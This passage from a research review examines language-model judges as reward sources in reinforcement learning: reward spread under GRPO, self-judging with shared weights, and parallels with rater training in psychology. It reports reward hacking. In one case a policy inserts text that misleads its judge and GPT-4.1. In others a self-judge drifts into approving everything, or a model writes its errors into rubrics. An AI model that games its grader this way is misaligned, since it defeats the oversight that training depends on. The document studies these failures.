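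Wang and colleagues also found that training on verdicts alone made a judge's reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing, which the training had not covered. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward also depended on matching the human points, consistency on HelpSteer3 rose to 0.37. Rewarding the reasons alone did not work, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

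The study trained one policy with a judge trained on reasons and another with a judge trained on verdicts. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model compares answers, the first policy scored 69.1 on creative writing and the second scored 62.0. On hard prompts they scored 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping margins of error. But the judge trained on reasons was also more accurate, by 2.2 points on RM-Bench and 6.3 on JudgeBench, so its better reasons may not explain its policy's higher scores. The study did not train a policy with the original judge, so it can't show whether the decline in reasons did any damage.

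The paper calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". AI safety researchers normally use that term for a model that behaves well in training to keep goals its developers would reject. The findings here don't require such deception, since a judge rewarded only for verdicts has no incentive to keep checking evidence when an easier cue works as well.

### When the gold standard is misled too

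Liu and colleagues, whose reasoning judges gained mainly in formatting from GRPO, compared those judges with others that give a score immediately. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, which graded the training examples for the smaller Qwen3 judges and later graded the policies trained with those judges. They measured static agreement on 738 fixed answers using Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

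| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Policies after long training, as graded by the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a marking guide for each prompt | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, never shown the gold standard's reasoning | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold standard's reasoning | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
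| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | Very high scores |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | Very high scores |

Static agreement does not distinguish the judges that trained successful policies from those that trained failing ones. The judge with the highest agreement in the table trained policies that failed, while a 4-billion-parameter judge whose agreement was nearly four points lower trained policies that scored very well. The failing policies received close to the maximum reward of 9 from their own judges as their gold-standard scores dropped. Using a larger judge delayed the drop but did not prevent it, and neither did penalizing drift from the starting model.

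The high scores were also a failure. The gold-standard scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. The researchers read more than 100 answers from one such policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it consistently failed to do what users asked. Its answers contained text that led the judge to treat them as good. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against this pattern did not help. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, was also misled. It preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

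So all six judges had weaknesses that a policy could find, and the outcomes in the table differ mainly in whether the gold standard shared them. Judges that learned from the gold standard's written reasoning may have copied its weaknesses along with its standards. That would explain why policies that exploited these judges also scored well with the gold standard, although the experiment does not test this directly.

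The 738 fixed answers of the static test could not have revealed any of this. The result is also a reason for caution about the two studies of judges' reasons, because both found some of their largest policy gains on Arena-Hard, the test on which this policy scored misleadingly well. Those gains would be more convincing if people read a sample of the answers.

### GRPO and the spread of rewards

The spacing of a judge's scores matters as well as their order, and under GRPO its effect is easy to work out. Suppose that we multiply every reward in a group by a positive number a and then add b. The mean becomes a × mean + b, and the standard deviation becomes a × standard deviation, so the advantage of answer i is

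[(a·r_i + b) − (a·mean + b)] / (a × standard deviation) = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

which is what it was before. It makes no difference whether a judge is harsh or lenient, or marks out of 1 or 100. A group in which the judge sees large differences therefore produces the same update as one in which it sees almost none:

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
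| 5, 9, 5, 1 | 5 | 2.83 | 0, 1.41, 0, −1.41 |
| 0.96, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.0071 | 0, 1.41, 0, −1.41 |
| 0.96, 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row the formula divides zero by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations then set the advantages to zero. The update does not fade as the rewards converge. It stays at full size until they are equal, and then disappears. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which softens this only when the spread is tinier still.)

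Full-size updates are harmless if the small differences are real. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models a judge's errors as independent, normally distributed noise, which lets us calculate how often the differences are real. Suppose a judge scores groups of four answers with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.01, and one answer's true score is one standard deviation above its group's average. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, that answer's advantage is almost certain to be positive. The probability falls to 88% when their standard deviation is 0.01 and to 59% when it is 0.002, not much better than chance. The updates are about equally large in all three cases.

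*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result about the whole update. For a given amount of noise in the rewards, the minimum error in GRPO's estimate of the right direction is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If their standard deviation shrinks to a tenth, the minimum error becomes a hundred times larger.

Random errors tend to cancel over many prompts, but consistent errors do not. For example, a judge might add 0.001 to any answer with a confident closing sentence. This bonus has no visible effect when the answers in a group vary widely in quality, but when they are otherwise tied, it determines every advantage, always in favor of the confident closing.

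### Leaving out the division

Some related algorithms subtract an average but do not divide afterward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that subtracting the group's mean is equivalent, apart from a constant factor, to RLOO, the algorithm Shang and colleagues used. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") also omits the division.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the effect of the division when training on finely graded scores from a conventional reward model. Removing the division raised a Llama-3.1-8B policy's score on Arena-Hard's creative writing from 61.1 to 68.1, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%. Two other versions of the training also improved on AlpacaEval without the division, though one lost 0.9 points on creative writing. The division made little difference on maths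 problems with rewards of 0 or 1, as one would expect when the rewards contain no noise.

Without the division, a judge with closely spaced scores causes a different problem: small differences in reward produce small updates, and the policy learns slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* develops a theory of this around reward variance, the variance of a judge's scores over the answers that a given policy is likely to write. It proves three things:

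1. If the average reward variance is V, the time that the policy needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3). Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum ten times longer. It applies to the true quality of the answers as well as to the judge's own scores.
2. A judge that ranks every pair correctly can be an arbitrarily slow teacher, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be a fast one. The perfect judge might give nearly the same score to every likely answer. The bad judge might give top marks to one excellent answer and put all the others in the wrong order, in which case the policy quickly learns to give the excellent answer.
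3. The best judge depends on the policy. A judge may separate one policy's answers clearly and give almost the same score to everything that another policy writes.

The second and third proofs use a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and all three assume that training computes its updates exactly. The researchers therefore also ran experiments with real language models. They trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and built a sixth by compressing the scores of the "true" reward, which also came from a reward model, without changing their order. The sixth had perfect accuracy and a reward variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. With RLOO, it improved the policy significantly more slowly than the less accurate reward models did.

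Across the six judges, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The negative correlation is largely due to the sixth judge, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, and they warn that the relationship can differ with other sets of judges.

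A judge with widely spread scores can still be a poor one. In a further experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training on it raised its own reward the most, but true quality did not rise to match. The advantage of a wide spread also shrank in longer runs. With imperfect judges, the true reward levelled off earlier and sometimes fell, because the policies had begun to exploit the judges' errors.

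GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which would cancel a uniform compression, so the sixth judge might do well under GRPO because its scores contain no errors. When an ordinary judge gives closely spaced scores, the policy learns slowly without the division and learns from the judge's errors with it.

### An accurate judge that gave everything full marks

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a real case. The judges marked answers to science questions against about seven or eight criteria per question, and the weighted total of the marks was the reward. Most of the judges were probes, which are small classifiers that read a frozen language model's internal state and estimate the probability that an answer meets a criterion, without any written verdict. The probes learned from GPT-4o's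 marks.

The researchers used each judge to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, sampling four answers per prompt. GPT-4o then graded each policy on 100 new questions.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers (macro-F1) | Score of the trained policy | Average standard deviation of rewards within a group | Groups in which all four rewards exceed 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
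| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.032 | 12.5% |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.0005 | 100% |
| 8B with written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.102 | 12.5% |

The policy scored 0.232 before training, and training with any of the judges raised its score. The most accurate judge raised it least, and the 8-billion-parameter judge with written verdicts, by far the least accurate, trained the second-best policy. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 0.0005 multiplies the differences between rewards by about 2,000. The factor is about 31 for the 1.7B probe and about 10 for the judge with written verdicts.

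The evidence for this explanation is thin. Xie and colleagues measured the spread on eight groups of answers per judge and trained each policy once. The 95% confidence intervals for the best and worst trained policies overlap slightly (0.573 to 0.708 and 0.432 to 0.575). The probes that supplied the rewards also differed slightly from those in the static test, because the researchers refitted them on a smaller set of examples.

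The timing of the measurement matters more, because it was taken at step 800, when each policy had already trained with its judge for a long time. A policy that learns to satisfy its judge completely will get rewards near the maximum, so the uniform scores may be a result of reward hacking and not the cause of the weak policy. One answer from the policy trained with the 8B probe supports this explanation, since it was full of repeated stray formatting and GPT-4o gave it no credit. Measuring the spread of scores in the first few steps would distinguish the two explanations. If the 8B probe already gave nearly equal scores to the untrained policy's answers, the lack of spread came before any reward hacking.

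### Checking a side-effect evaluator's reasons and spread

The benchmark scores for SPARK and URPO don't measure the quality of the judges' reasons or the spread of the scores they give. Both methods reward judging exercises for the final verdict or ranking, as did the verdict-only training in *R-Align* and in Wang and colleagues' study, so the judges' reasons could have gotten worse while their accuracy rose. SPARK's reflection exercises may offer some protection, because a model that has to correct a wrong answer benefits from knowing what is wrong with it. Comparing the judges' reasons with human comments before and after training would show whether the reasons got worse.

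A developer can measure the spread before starting reinforcement learning. The judge scores several answers from the policy to each of a few hundred prompts, then scores the same answers again with a reworded prompt. If the scores of two answers to the same prompt typically differ by less than the two scores of a single answer, GRPO will mostly amplify noise. The answers have to come from the policy that will be trained, because the spread depends on the policy. The developer should also repeat the measurement during training, because answers become more alike as the policy improves.

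Liu and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, which avoided most of the ties that whole-number ratings produce. If the judge gave 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the reward was 7.4. GRPO can then rank responses in nearly every group, but the differences that averaging adds are small and may be noise.

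## Can a model oversee outputs that come from its own weights?

In nearly all of those reinforcement learning experiments, the judge was a separate model from the policy. With a side-effect evaluator, the same weights usually write an answer in response to one prompt and judge it in response to another. If that evaluator supplies the reward, every update to the policy also changes the judge.

### The case for sharing weights

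The main attraction of a shared judge is that it changes with the policy and can practise on the policy's current answers, while a frozen judge falls behind. This was also an argument for SPARK. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains a model to reason about audio, adds that a judge copied from the policy has a standard close to the policy's ability. Such a judge may be less likely to give all the policy's answers the same score.

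Sharing weights also takes less compute. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft-SVeRL* that it removes the need to run a separate reward model during training, and that it works where no stronger judge is available. It also avoids the mismatch in lineage between reward model and policy that was associated with worse policies in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments.

### Errors that the judge and the policy share

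Suppose a policy misreads a problem in three of four rollouts and solves it in the fourth. A judge with the same weights may well misread it the same way. If the judge approves the three wrong answers and rejects the right one, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO then gives the right answer an advantage of −1.73, so training makes that answer less likely. A separate judge also makes mistakes, but it is less likely to make this one.

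By 2024, Panickssery and others had found that language models favour their own writing when they act as judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges also favour other models that resemble them. They measured resemblance by how often two models agree, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

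Two unrelated models that each get 90% of questions right would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would be expected to agree on 82%. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Nine judge models with 7 to 72 billion parameters marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without seeing the solutions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because a good judge resembles good models and should mark them highly. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were still 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the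 Llama model was ten points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

A general preference for similar models would do no harm under GRPO, because all the rollouts in a group come from one policy and a bonus they all receive cancels out. Failing to notice particular mistakes would do harm. The remaining correlation suggests that judges miss the mistakes they would make themselves, but Goel and colleagues compared each model's total scores and did not trace individual errors.

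They also found that models gained more from training on a weaker model's labels when the two models were less alike. This supports the idea that a model can learn more from a different judge than from a near-copy of itself. However, they found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so a separate judge offers less protection than it used to. All nine judges date from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

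### A judge that learned to say yes

Sharing weights also allows training to raise the reward without improving the answers. A policy's average reward is each possible answer's probability times its score, summed over all the answers. Training can change only the probabilities when the judge is fixed, but it can also change the scores when the judge shares the policy's weights. The average can then rise because the judge has become more lenient.

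Dash and colleagues tested this on Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. Their training prompts contained requirements that a program can check, but the reward came from a language model. For each prompt, this model answered yes or no to every item on a checklist that DeepSeek-R1 had written in advance. If a prompt requires exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", an answer that breaks only the last rule passes two of three items and earns partial credit. A program then scored the trained policy on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts with the same kinds of requirements.

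| Judge during training | Training steps | IFEval score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 73.9 |
| The policy itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1 |
| A frozen copy of the original policy | 200 | 73.8 |
| The policy itself, with labelled examples and a strong penalty on "yes" | 100 | 74.8 |
| The same, with a weaker penalty | 100 | 75.6 |
| Labelled and replayed examples, three votes per item | 100 | 76.3 |
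| Labelled and replayed examples, eight votes per item | 100 | 77.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a separate model | 200 | 82.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a separate model | 200 | 84.0 |
| The rule-checking program | 200 | 87.2 |

When the judge could change during training and there were no safeguards, the policy lost almost 19 points while its reward improved. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse because the judge comes to approve nearly every item, whether or not the answer satisfies it. Using a frozen copy of the original policy as the judge neither improved nor harmed the policy, although that run was shorter.

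Leniency doesn't fully explain the loss. Once a judge approves everything, the GRPO advantages are zero, so the rewards no longer change the policy's answers and the policy's score should level off. The policy may have learned from increasingly bad verdicts before that point. Or training the verdicts may have damaged the answers directly, since both depend on the same weights and the runs had no penalty on drift. Batjargal and Tomuro's coding model also drifted far when a single adapter was used for two tasks.

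To illustrate the safeguards, suppose the judge votes eight times on each item for the answer about Paris. It gives eight yes votes for the three bullet points, seven for the topic, and three for avoiding "travel".

- **Repeated votes:** an item passes if at least 75% of the votes are yes, so the first two items pass and the third fails. One stray vote can't decide the reward.
- **Replayed examples:** the judge later trains on its own confident verdicts. The items that passed become examples of "yes". The third becomes an example of "no", because its share of yes votes is no higher than 37.5%. With four or five yes votes, it would have been too uncertain to use.
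- **Labelled examples:** the judge also trains on answers whose correct verdicts are already known. These are the only safeguard that brings in information from outside the model.
- **A penalty on "yes":** because the answer failed an item, training makes the judge less inclined to vote yes on it. As written, the rule covers every item with at least one yes vote, including the two that the answer satisfied. That may be why the stronger penalty did worse.

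With all four safeguards, the policy finished 3.1 points above where it began. The standard error of a score on 541 prompts is about 1.9 points, so the differences of 0.7 or 0.8 between versions mean little. These runs also ended at step 100, whereas Dash and colleagues measured the collapse at step 400, so the safeguards may only have delayed it.

Separate judges did much better, even though they were lenient too. GPT-OSS-20B approved 28% of the requirements that the untrained policy's answers failed to meet, but its leniency could not grow during training. It is also larger and follows instructions better, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separate weights.

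Scores can become inflated even when the judge's weights stay fixed. In Wu and Raghunathan's feedback loop, Qwen3-8B, with no further training, gave its own revised solutions increasingly high scores while accuracy stalled. This probably happened because the model revised each solution to satisfy the judge, and the loop stopped once a revision did so.

### Keeping part of the judging separate

Several methods from 2026 involve the policy in judging but keep part of the process outside its control. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) has one model write both the answers and the rubrics (lists of criteria for marking an answer to one question), while a small frozen model marks the answers. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (RACE; Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps that division of labour but changes when each part trains. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains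 a separate judge alongside a policy that answers questions by searching documents.

| Method | What the policy's weights do | What is fixed while the policy trains | Outside information about quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM and RACE | Write answers and rubrics | A 1.7-billion-parameter model that applies the rubrics | None |
| Self-trained verification | Write and revise answers | A judge trained beforehand | Reference solutions and correct final answers |
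| ARCO | Choose searches and give answers | A reference copy that keeps the judge's rubrics readable | Whether each final answer was correct |

EvoLM alternates between 50 steps of training on answers and 50 steps of training on rubrics. In the rubric phase, Qwen3-8B writes several rubrics for a question, and the frozen judge uses each one to score two existing answers. The reward is

0.7 × (score of the preferred answer − score of the other) + 0.3 if the format is valid

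A valid rubric that leads to scores of 0.9 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the other earns 0.65, and one that reverses those scores earns −0.05. In the version with the best published results, the "preferred" answer is the later one, because Li and colleagues assume that the current policy answers better than it did 20 to 100 steps earlier. If the policy gets worse, training will reward rubrics that favor the worse answers.

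When the frozen judge applied the rubrics, the score on RewardBench 2 rose from 26.2, about chance, to 46.0. The Ties domain accounts for almost 40% of that gain. Some of the improvement carried over to Qwen3-8B, a judge that took no part in the training. When it applied the rubrics, the score rose from 39.7 to 62.4.

EvoLM's trained policy averaged 69.3 on twelve tests. A policy trained with a Skywork reward model averaged 59.7, although that reward model scores 86.4 on RewardBench 2. In a closer comparison, a policy trained with the same frozen judge but rubrics from the original Qwen3-8B averaged 67.5. EvoLM's lead of nearly two points over that policy comes entirely from two coding tests. On the other ten, EvoLM was 0.2 points behind on average.

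These averages barely change with the judge. When Li and colleagues replaced the frozen judge with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the RewardBench 2 score fell to 22.1, below chance, yet the policy still averaged 67.9. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, it averaged 69.0. So much of the score probably comes from the starting model, which the main comparison leaves out. Using two separate models for answers and rubrics also gave 69.3, so sharing weights between these two roles doesn't seem to lower the average, and it saves half the memory.

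Freezing the judge doesn't remove shared errors, because the policy can write its errors into the rubric. In one example, the problem is to find the largest area with a perimeter of 48, and the trained rubric puts 80% of the marks on one criterion that contains the expected answer, 144, so the small judge only has to match the number. The rubric's answer is right here, but if it were wrong, the judge would reward the policy's mistake and mark down the correct answer. Over training, the share of criteria containing an expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%.

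EvoLM's rubrics also did better than the original model's on subjects outside their training. On pairs of answers to health questions, scores based on EvoLM's rubrics agreed with scores based on experts' rubrics 58.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the original model's rubrics. On research questions, agreement was 59.3% with EvoLM's rubrics and 57.2% with the original model's. Guessing would give 50%, so 58% agreement is still too low to rely on for judging health advice.

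Chen and colleagues ran EvoLM's procedure for longer, but the policy's average on five tests rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000. They also found that all of the answers to a prompt received exactly the same reward for 27–32% of prompts up to step 800 and for 44% at step 1,000. The late rise depends on a single measurement with 100 prompts, but even at the earlier rates, the policy learned nothing from more than a quarter of the training prompts.

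When the answers in a group get the same reward, RACE checks whether the answers differ. If they are nearly identical, it skips the group. If they differ, it attributes the equal rewards to the rubric and saves the answers for rubric training. It also switches between the two phases based on the rewards instead of every 50 steps. After 500 policy updates, its policy averaged 73.0 on eight tests, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM, and its rubrics scored 3.2 points higher on RewardBench 2.

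However, RACE has no independent check on which saved answer is better. It takes the answers that scored highest and lowest under the old rubric and rewards a new rubric for separating them in the same direction. The saved groups are those whose answers scored nearly the same under the old rubric, and a fixed rule breaks ties. Training may therefore produce a rubric that exaggerates a difference that was noise.

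### Using self-judgement as advice

Wu and Raghunathan avoid this problem by using the judge's feedback only as advice. They freeze the judge they trained with reference solutions and now use the same feedback loop to train the policy. The policy's reward depends on whether its final answer matches the known one, so bad advice can waste an attempt but cannot lead to reward for a wrong answer.

The experiment began with a policy that ordinary RLVR could no longer improve. Training with the judge's comments raised the policy's first-attempt success rate without the judge from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems, and from 10.7% to 14.7% on problems that the original Qwen3-8B had never solved. The same number of extra steps of ordinary RLVR gave no gain.

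A further run replaced the trained judge with the policy's own comments, so that one set of weights did both jobs:

| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR only | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| With the policy's own comments | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| With the trained judge's comments | 31.2 | 43.3 |

The policy's own comments accounted for about 80% of the gain on first attempts and 70% of the gain after feedback. This is the most favourable result for shared weights. The method requires a known answer for every training problem, so it does not extend to essays or advice.

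ARCO also relies on known answers. Its judge scores every search the policy makes, and training pushes these scores to add up to 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The outcome fixes only the total, so scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for three searches satisfy the rule as well as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Tian and colleagues report that ARCO produced more exact answers than every competing method in six comparisons, using policies with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Its leads over the best competitor were 0.8 to 2.8 points on tests of 500 questions. Each lead is too small to be convincing alone, but it is encouraging that all six favor ARCO.

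AudioRSI keeps the policy's own verdicts in the reward but adds a reward for the correct answer. The judge compares each line of reasoning with the others for the same problem and scores it by the share of comparisons it wins. If every comparison has one winner, the average score in a group is always one half, so the judge cannot inflate it by becoming lenient. Comparisons do not protect against shared errors, though. When all the final answers in a group are right, only the judge's preferences distinguish the lines of reasoning, and an algorithm that divides by the standard deviation would give those preferences full weight.

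*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for meeting its own rubric could write a few trivial criteria that any answer satisfies. Its training method therefore also rewards answers that meet a rubric from an existing dataset.

### What large developers do

At least two large developers use a policy as its own judge. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with about a trillion parameters that ranks its own answers to open-ended prompts. Moonshot combines several outside signals:

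- Before reinforcement learning, the model learns to judge from public and in-house preference data.
- During training, it compares its answers in pairs against written rubrics. Some state the company's general values, some target known forms of reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of prompt.
- Moonshot keeps updating the judge on rollouts from tasks with checkable answers.

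Moonshot also uses a separate judge to detect factual claims that the context does not support, so the policy does not judge everything itself. Pairwise ranking should prevent the model from simply approving every output. But the model may weigh most of the rubrics against its "internal priors" (Moonshot's term), so the policy and the judge could still share errors.

Moonshot claims that practice on checkable tasks improves the judge's verdicts on subjective ones, but its account of the method includes no measurement of the judge's accuracy. Results from smaller models are mixed. SPARK's practice in maths carried over to other subjects, but URPO's judge depended on preference data. Moonshot's preference data and human-written rubrics may therefore be responsible for much of any improvement in the judge's subjective verdicts.

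*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. For tasks that a program cannot check, the policy acts as its own generative reward model, and DeepSeek trains it to answer and judge at the same time. The company presents this as a replacement for a conventional reward model trained on extensive human annotation. The outside signal comes from rubric-based training data. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust and attributes this to the model's reasoning ability. Training the same policy with a frozen copy of the judge would show how much of the claimed robustness depends on updating the two together.

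## What does research on training human raters show, and how far does it apply?

Employers use supervisors' ratings to decide whom to promote and what to pay, and psychologists have been trying to improve those ratings since at least the 1940s. For about thirty years, most psychologists measured success by how the ratings looked, and the supervisors they trained learned to produce ratings that looked right. Researchers then began comparing ratings with an outside standard and developed a kind of training that does better by that measure. This history suggests what to check when a model gains on a reward benchmark, but only by analogy, because findings about supervisors aren't direct evidence about language models.

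### Training raters to avoid errors

A typical rating form lists several dimensions of performance, such as resolving conflict or motivating staff, each with its own scale. Psychologists worried about two patterns in the completed forms. One is halo, where a person gets much the same rating on every dimension, as if the rater had formed a single impression. The other is leniency, where nearly everyone gets high ratings. In rater error training, raters learn about these patterns, see examples, and are told to avoid them. In 1975, a short lecture to 90 managers was enough to reduce halo in their ratings.

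But both patterns can be correct. People who are good at one part of a job are often good at the rest, and an employer that chooses staff carefully and loses the weakest ones should have mostly good staff. Raters trained to spread out and lower their ratings may do so regardless of how well people perform. Researchers also disagreed about which errors they were trying to reduce: *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than 20 articles and found that definitions and measures of rating errors varied among them.

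Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, counts only three studies of error training published before 1981 that checked accuracy. Two were by Walter Borman, whose *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979) found less halo after training but no gain in accuracy. In the third, by Bernardin and Pence (1980), students who had received error training rated less accurately than students with no training.

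Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, ran a fuller test with 108 students in four equal groups. The students watched six short videos of actors playing managers talking with a problem employee, and rated each manager on five dimensions from 1 to 7. Three groups first had 90 minutes of training. One learned about rating errors, and another had "accuracy training", which explained what good and bad performance looks like on each dimension and gave feedback on practice ratings. The third had a compressed mixture of the two.

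| Training | Spread of one manager's ratings across dimensions | Average rating compared with experts' | Average distance from expert scores | Correlation with expert scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | +0.27 | 1.33 | 0.68 |
| Error training | 1.30 | +0.38 | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy training | 0.90 | −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Both, compressed | 1.18 | −0.03 | 1.06 | 0.77 |

(The correlations are converted back from the transformed averages in the thesis.)

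Error training increased the spread of ratings by more than a third, as intended, but it did not reduce leniency, and the small change in distance from the expert scores could be due to chance. The correlation did improve, so the training had some benefit. The untrained students may have noticed differences between dimensions that they didn't record, and the trained students may have recorded more of them because they were told to spread their ratings out. Similarly, Feldhus and colleagues' work on Qwen2.5-7B suggested that a model's internal judgement can be better than its verdicts.

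Adding error training to accuracy training lowered the correlation from 0.84 to 0.77. Several students told Pulakos that they had spread their ratings out to avoid "errors", even though they would have preferred to rate a manager more evenly. The mixed course also covered twice as much material in the same 90 minutes, which may explain part of the drop.

Error training is the closest human parallel to a judge learning the format of a test. Trainees learned what a good set of ratings looks like without learning which managers were good, and this automatically improved the statistics that researchers used to measure success. A model that learns to end every judgement with a readable verdict can gain on a benchmark in the same way. The parallel is a little inexact, because an unreadable verdict is always a fault, while halo is sometimes accurate: a manager may really be similar across the traits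 being rated. Error training seems to have made raters less accurate in Bernardin and Pence's experiment, but learning a format shouldn't have that effect on a judge.

### Teaching a shared standard

In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed an alternative, frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters what each level of performance looks like. Pulakos's accuracy training was an early version. Gorman (2008), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy*, describes a 45-minute session for students who were about to rate managers:

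1. **Define the dimensions.** The trainer reads out definitions of analysis, decisiveness, leadership, confrontation and sensitivity, and explains the scale from 1 to 5.
2. **Give behavioural examples.** The trainer describes what a manager does to earn a 2 or a 4 on each dimension. Trainees then practise matching behaviours to dimensions. Stating the purpose of a meeting, for instance, counts towards leadership.
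3. **Rate a practice case.** Trainees watch a manager who does well on some dimensions and badly on others, and fill in the form.
4. **Compare with expert scores.** The trainer writes everyone's ratings on the board and reveals the scores that experts gave.
5. **Discuss the differences.** The trainer explains which behaviours justify each expert score.

Bernardin and Buckley's original plan used three written cases, showing outstanding, average and unsatisfactory work, and had trainees justify their ratings in writing. They meant the training for raters whose personal standards differed from their organisation's. Stamoulis tested whether such raters benefit most and found no sign that they do, but the test was unlikely to detect a difference because the raters classified as idiosyncratic were no less accurate than the others before training, and on one measure were more accurate.

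*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combined the results of earlier experiments to compare four kinds of rater training. Gorman reports that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations over control groups or no training. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included over four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training works.

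They also found that the gain depends on how researchers measure accuracy. It was largest for how accurately raters reported specific behaviour and for Borman's differential accuracy, the average correlation between a rater's scores and the experts' scores on each dimension. Leniency doesn't affect a correlation, so a rater who scores everyone two points too high can still get a perfect score.

The 0.83 probably overstates the effect of the shared standard. Stamoulis points out that in three of the first six studies, the frame-of-reference group practised rating and received feedback while the comparison groups mostly did not. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) separated the effects of practice, feedback and lessons about the standard, and used a more demanding control group. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback increased the benefit. Lessons about the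 standard made raters agree more with each other, but made them no more accurate than the control group. In *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs* (2000), feedback without any lesson also improved some kinds of accuracy. Consistent with these findings, Bernardin and Pence's early version of the training included neither practice nor feedback, and its trainees were no more accurate than untrained students.

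### Four ways to be one point out

In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach divided a rater's error into four components. Let d_ij be the rater's score for person i on dimension j, minus the expert score. Let D be the average of all these differences, D_i the average for one person, and D_j the average for one dimension. Then

mean of d_ij² = D² + mean of (D_i − D)² + mean of (D_j − D)² + mean of (d_ij − D_i − D_j + D)²

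The four terms measure errors of elevation, differential elevation, stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy, in that order. Despite the names, lower values are better.

Suppose that experts and four raters score two managers, Ann and Ben, on building rapport and handling conflict. Every rater is exactly one point out on every score, so all four have the same total error:

| | Ann: rapport | Ann: conflict | Ben: rapport | Ben: conflict | Component that contains the error | Overall ranking |
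|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | – | Ann first |
| Rater A | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | Elevation | Ann first |
| Rater B | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | Differential elevation | Tie |
| Rater C | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 | Stereotype accuracy | Ann first |
| Rater D | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Differential accuracy | Ann first |

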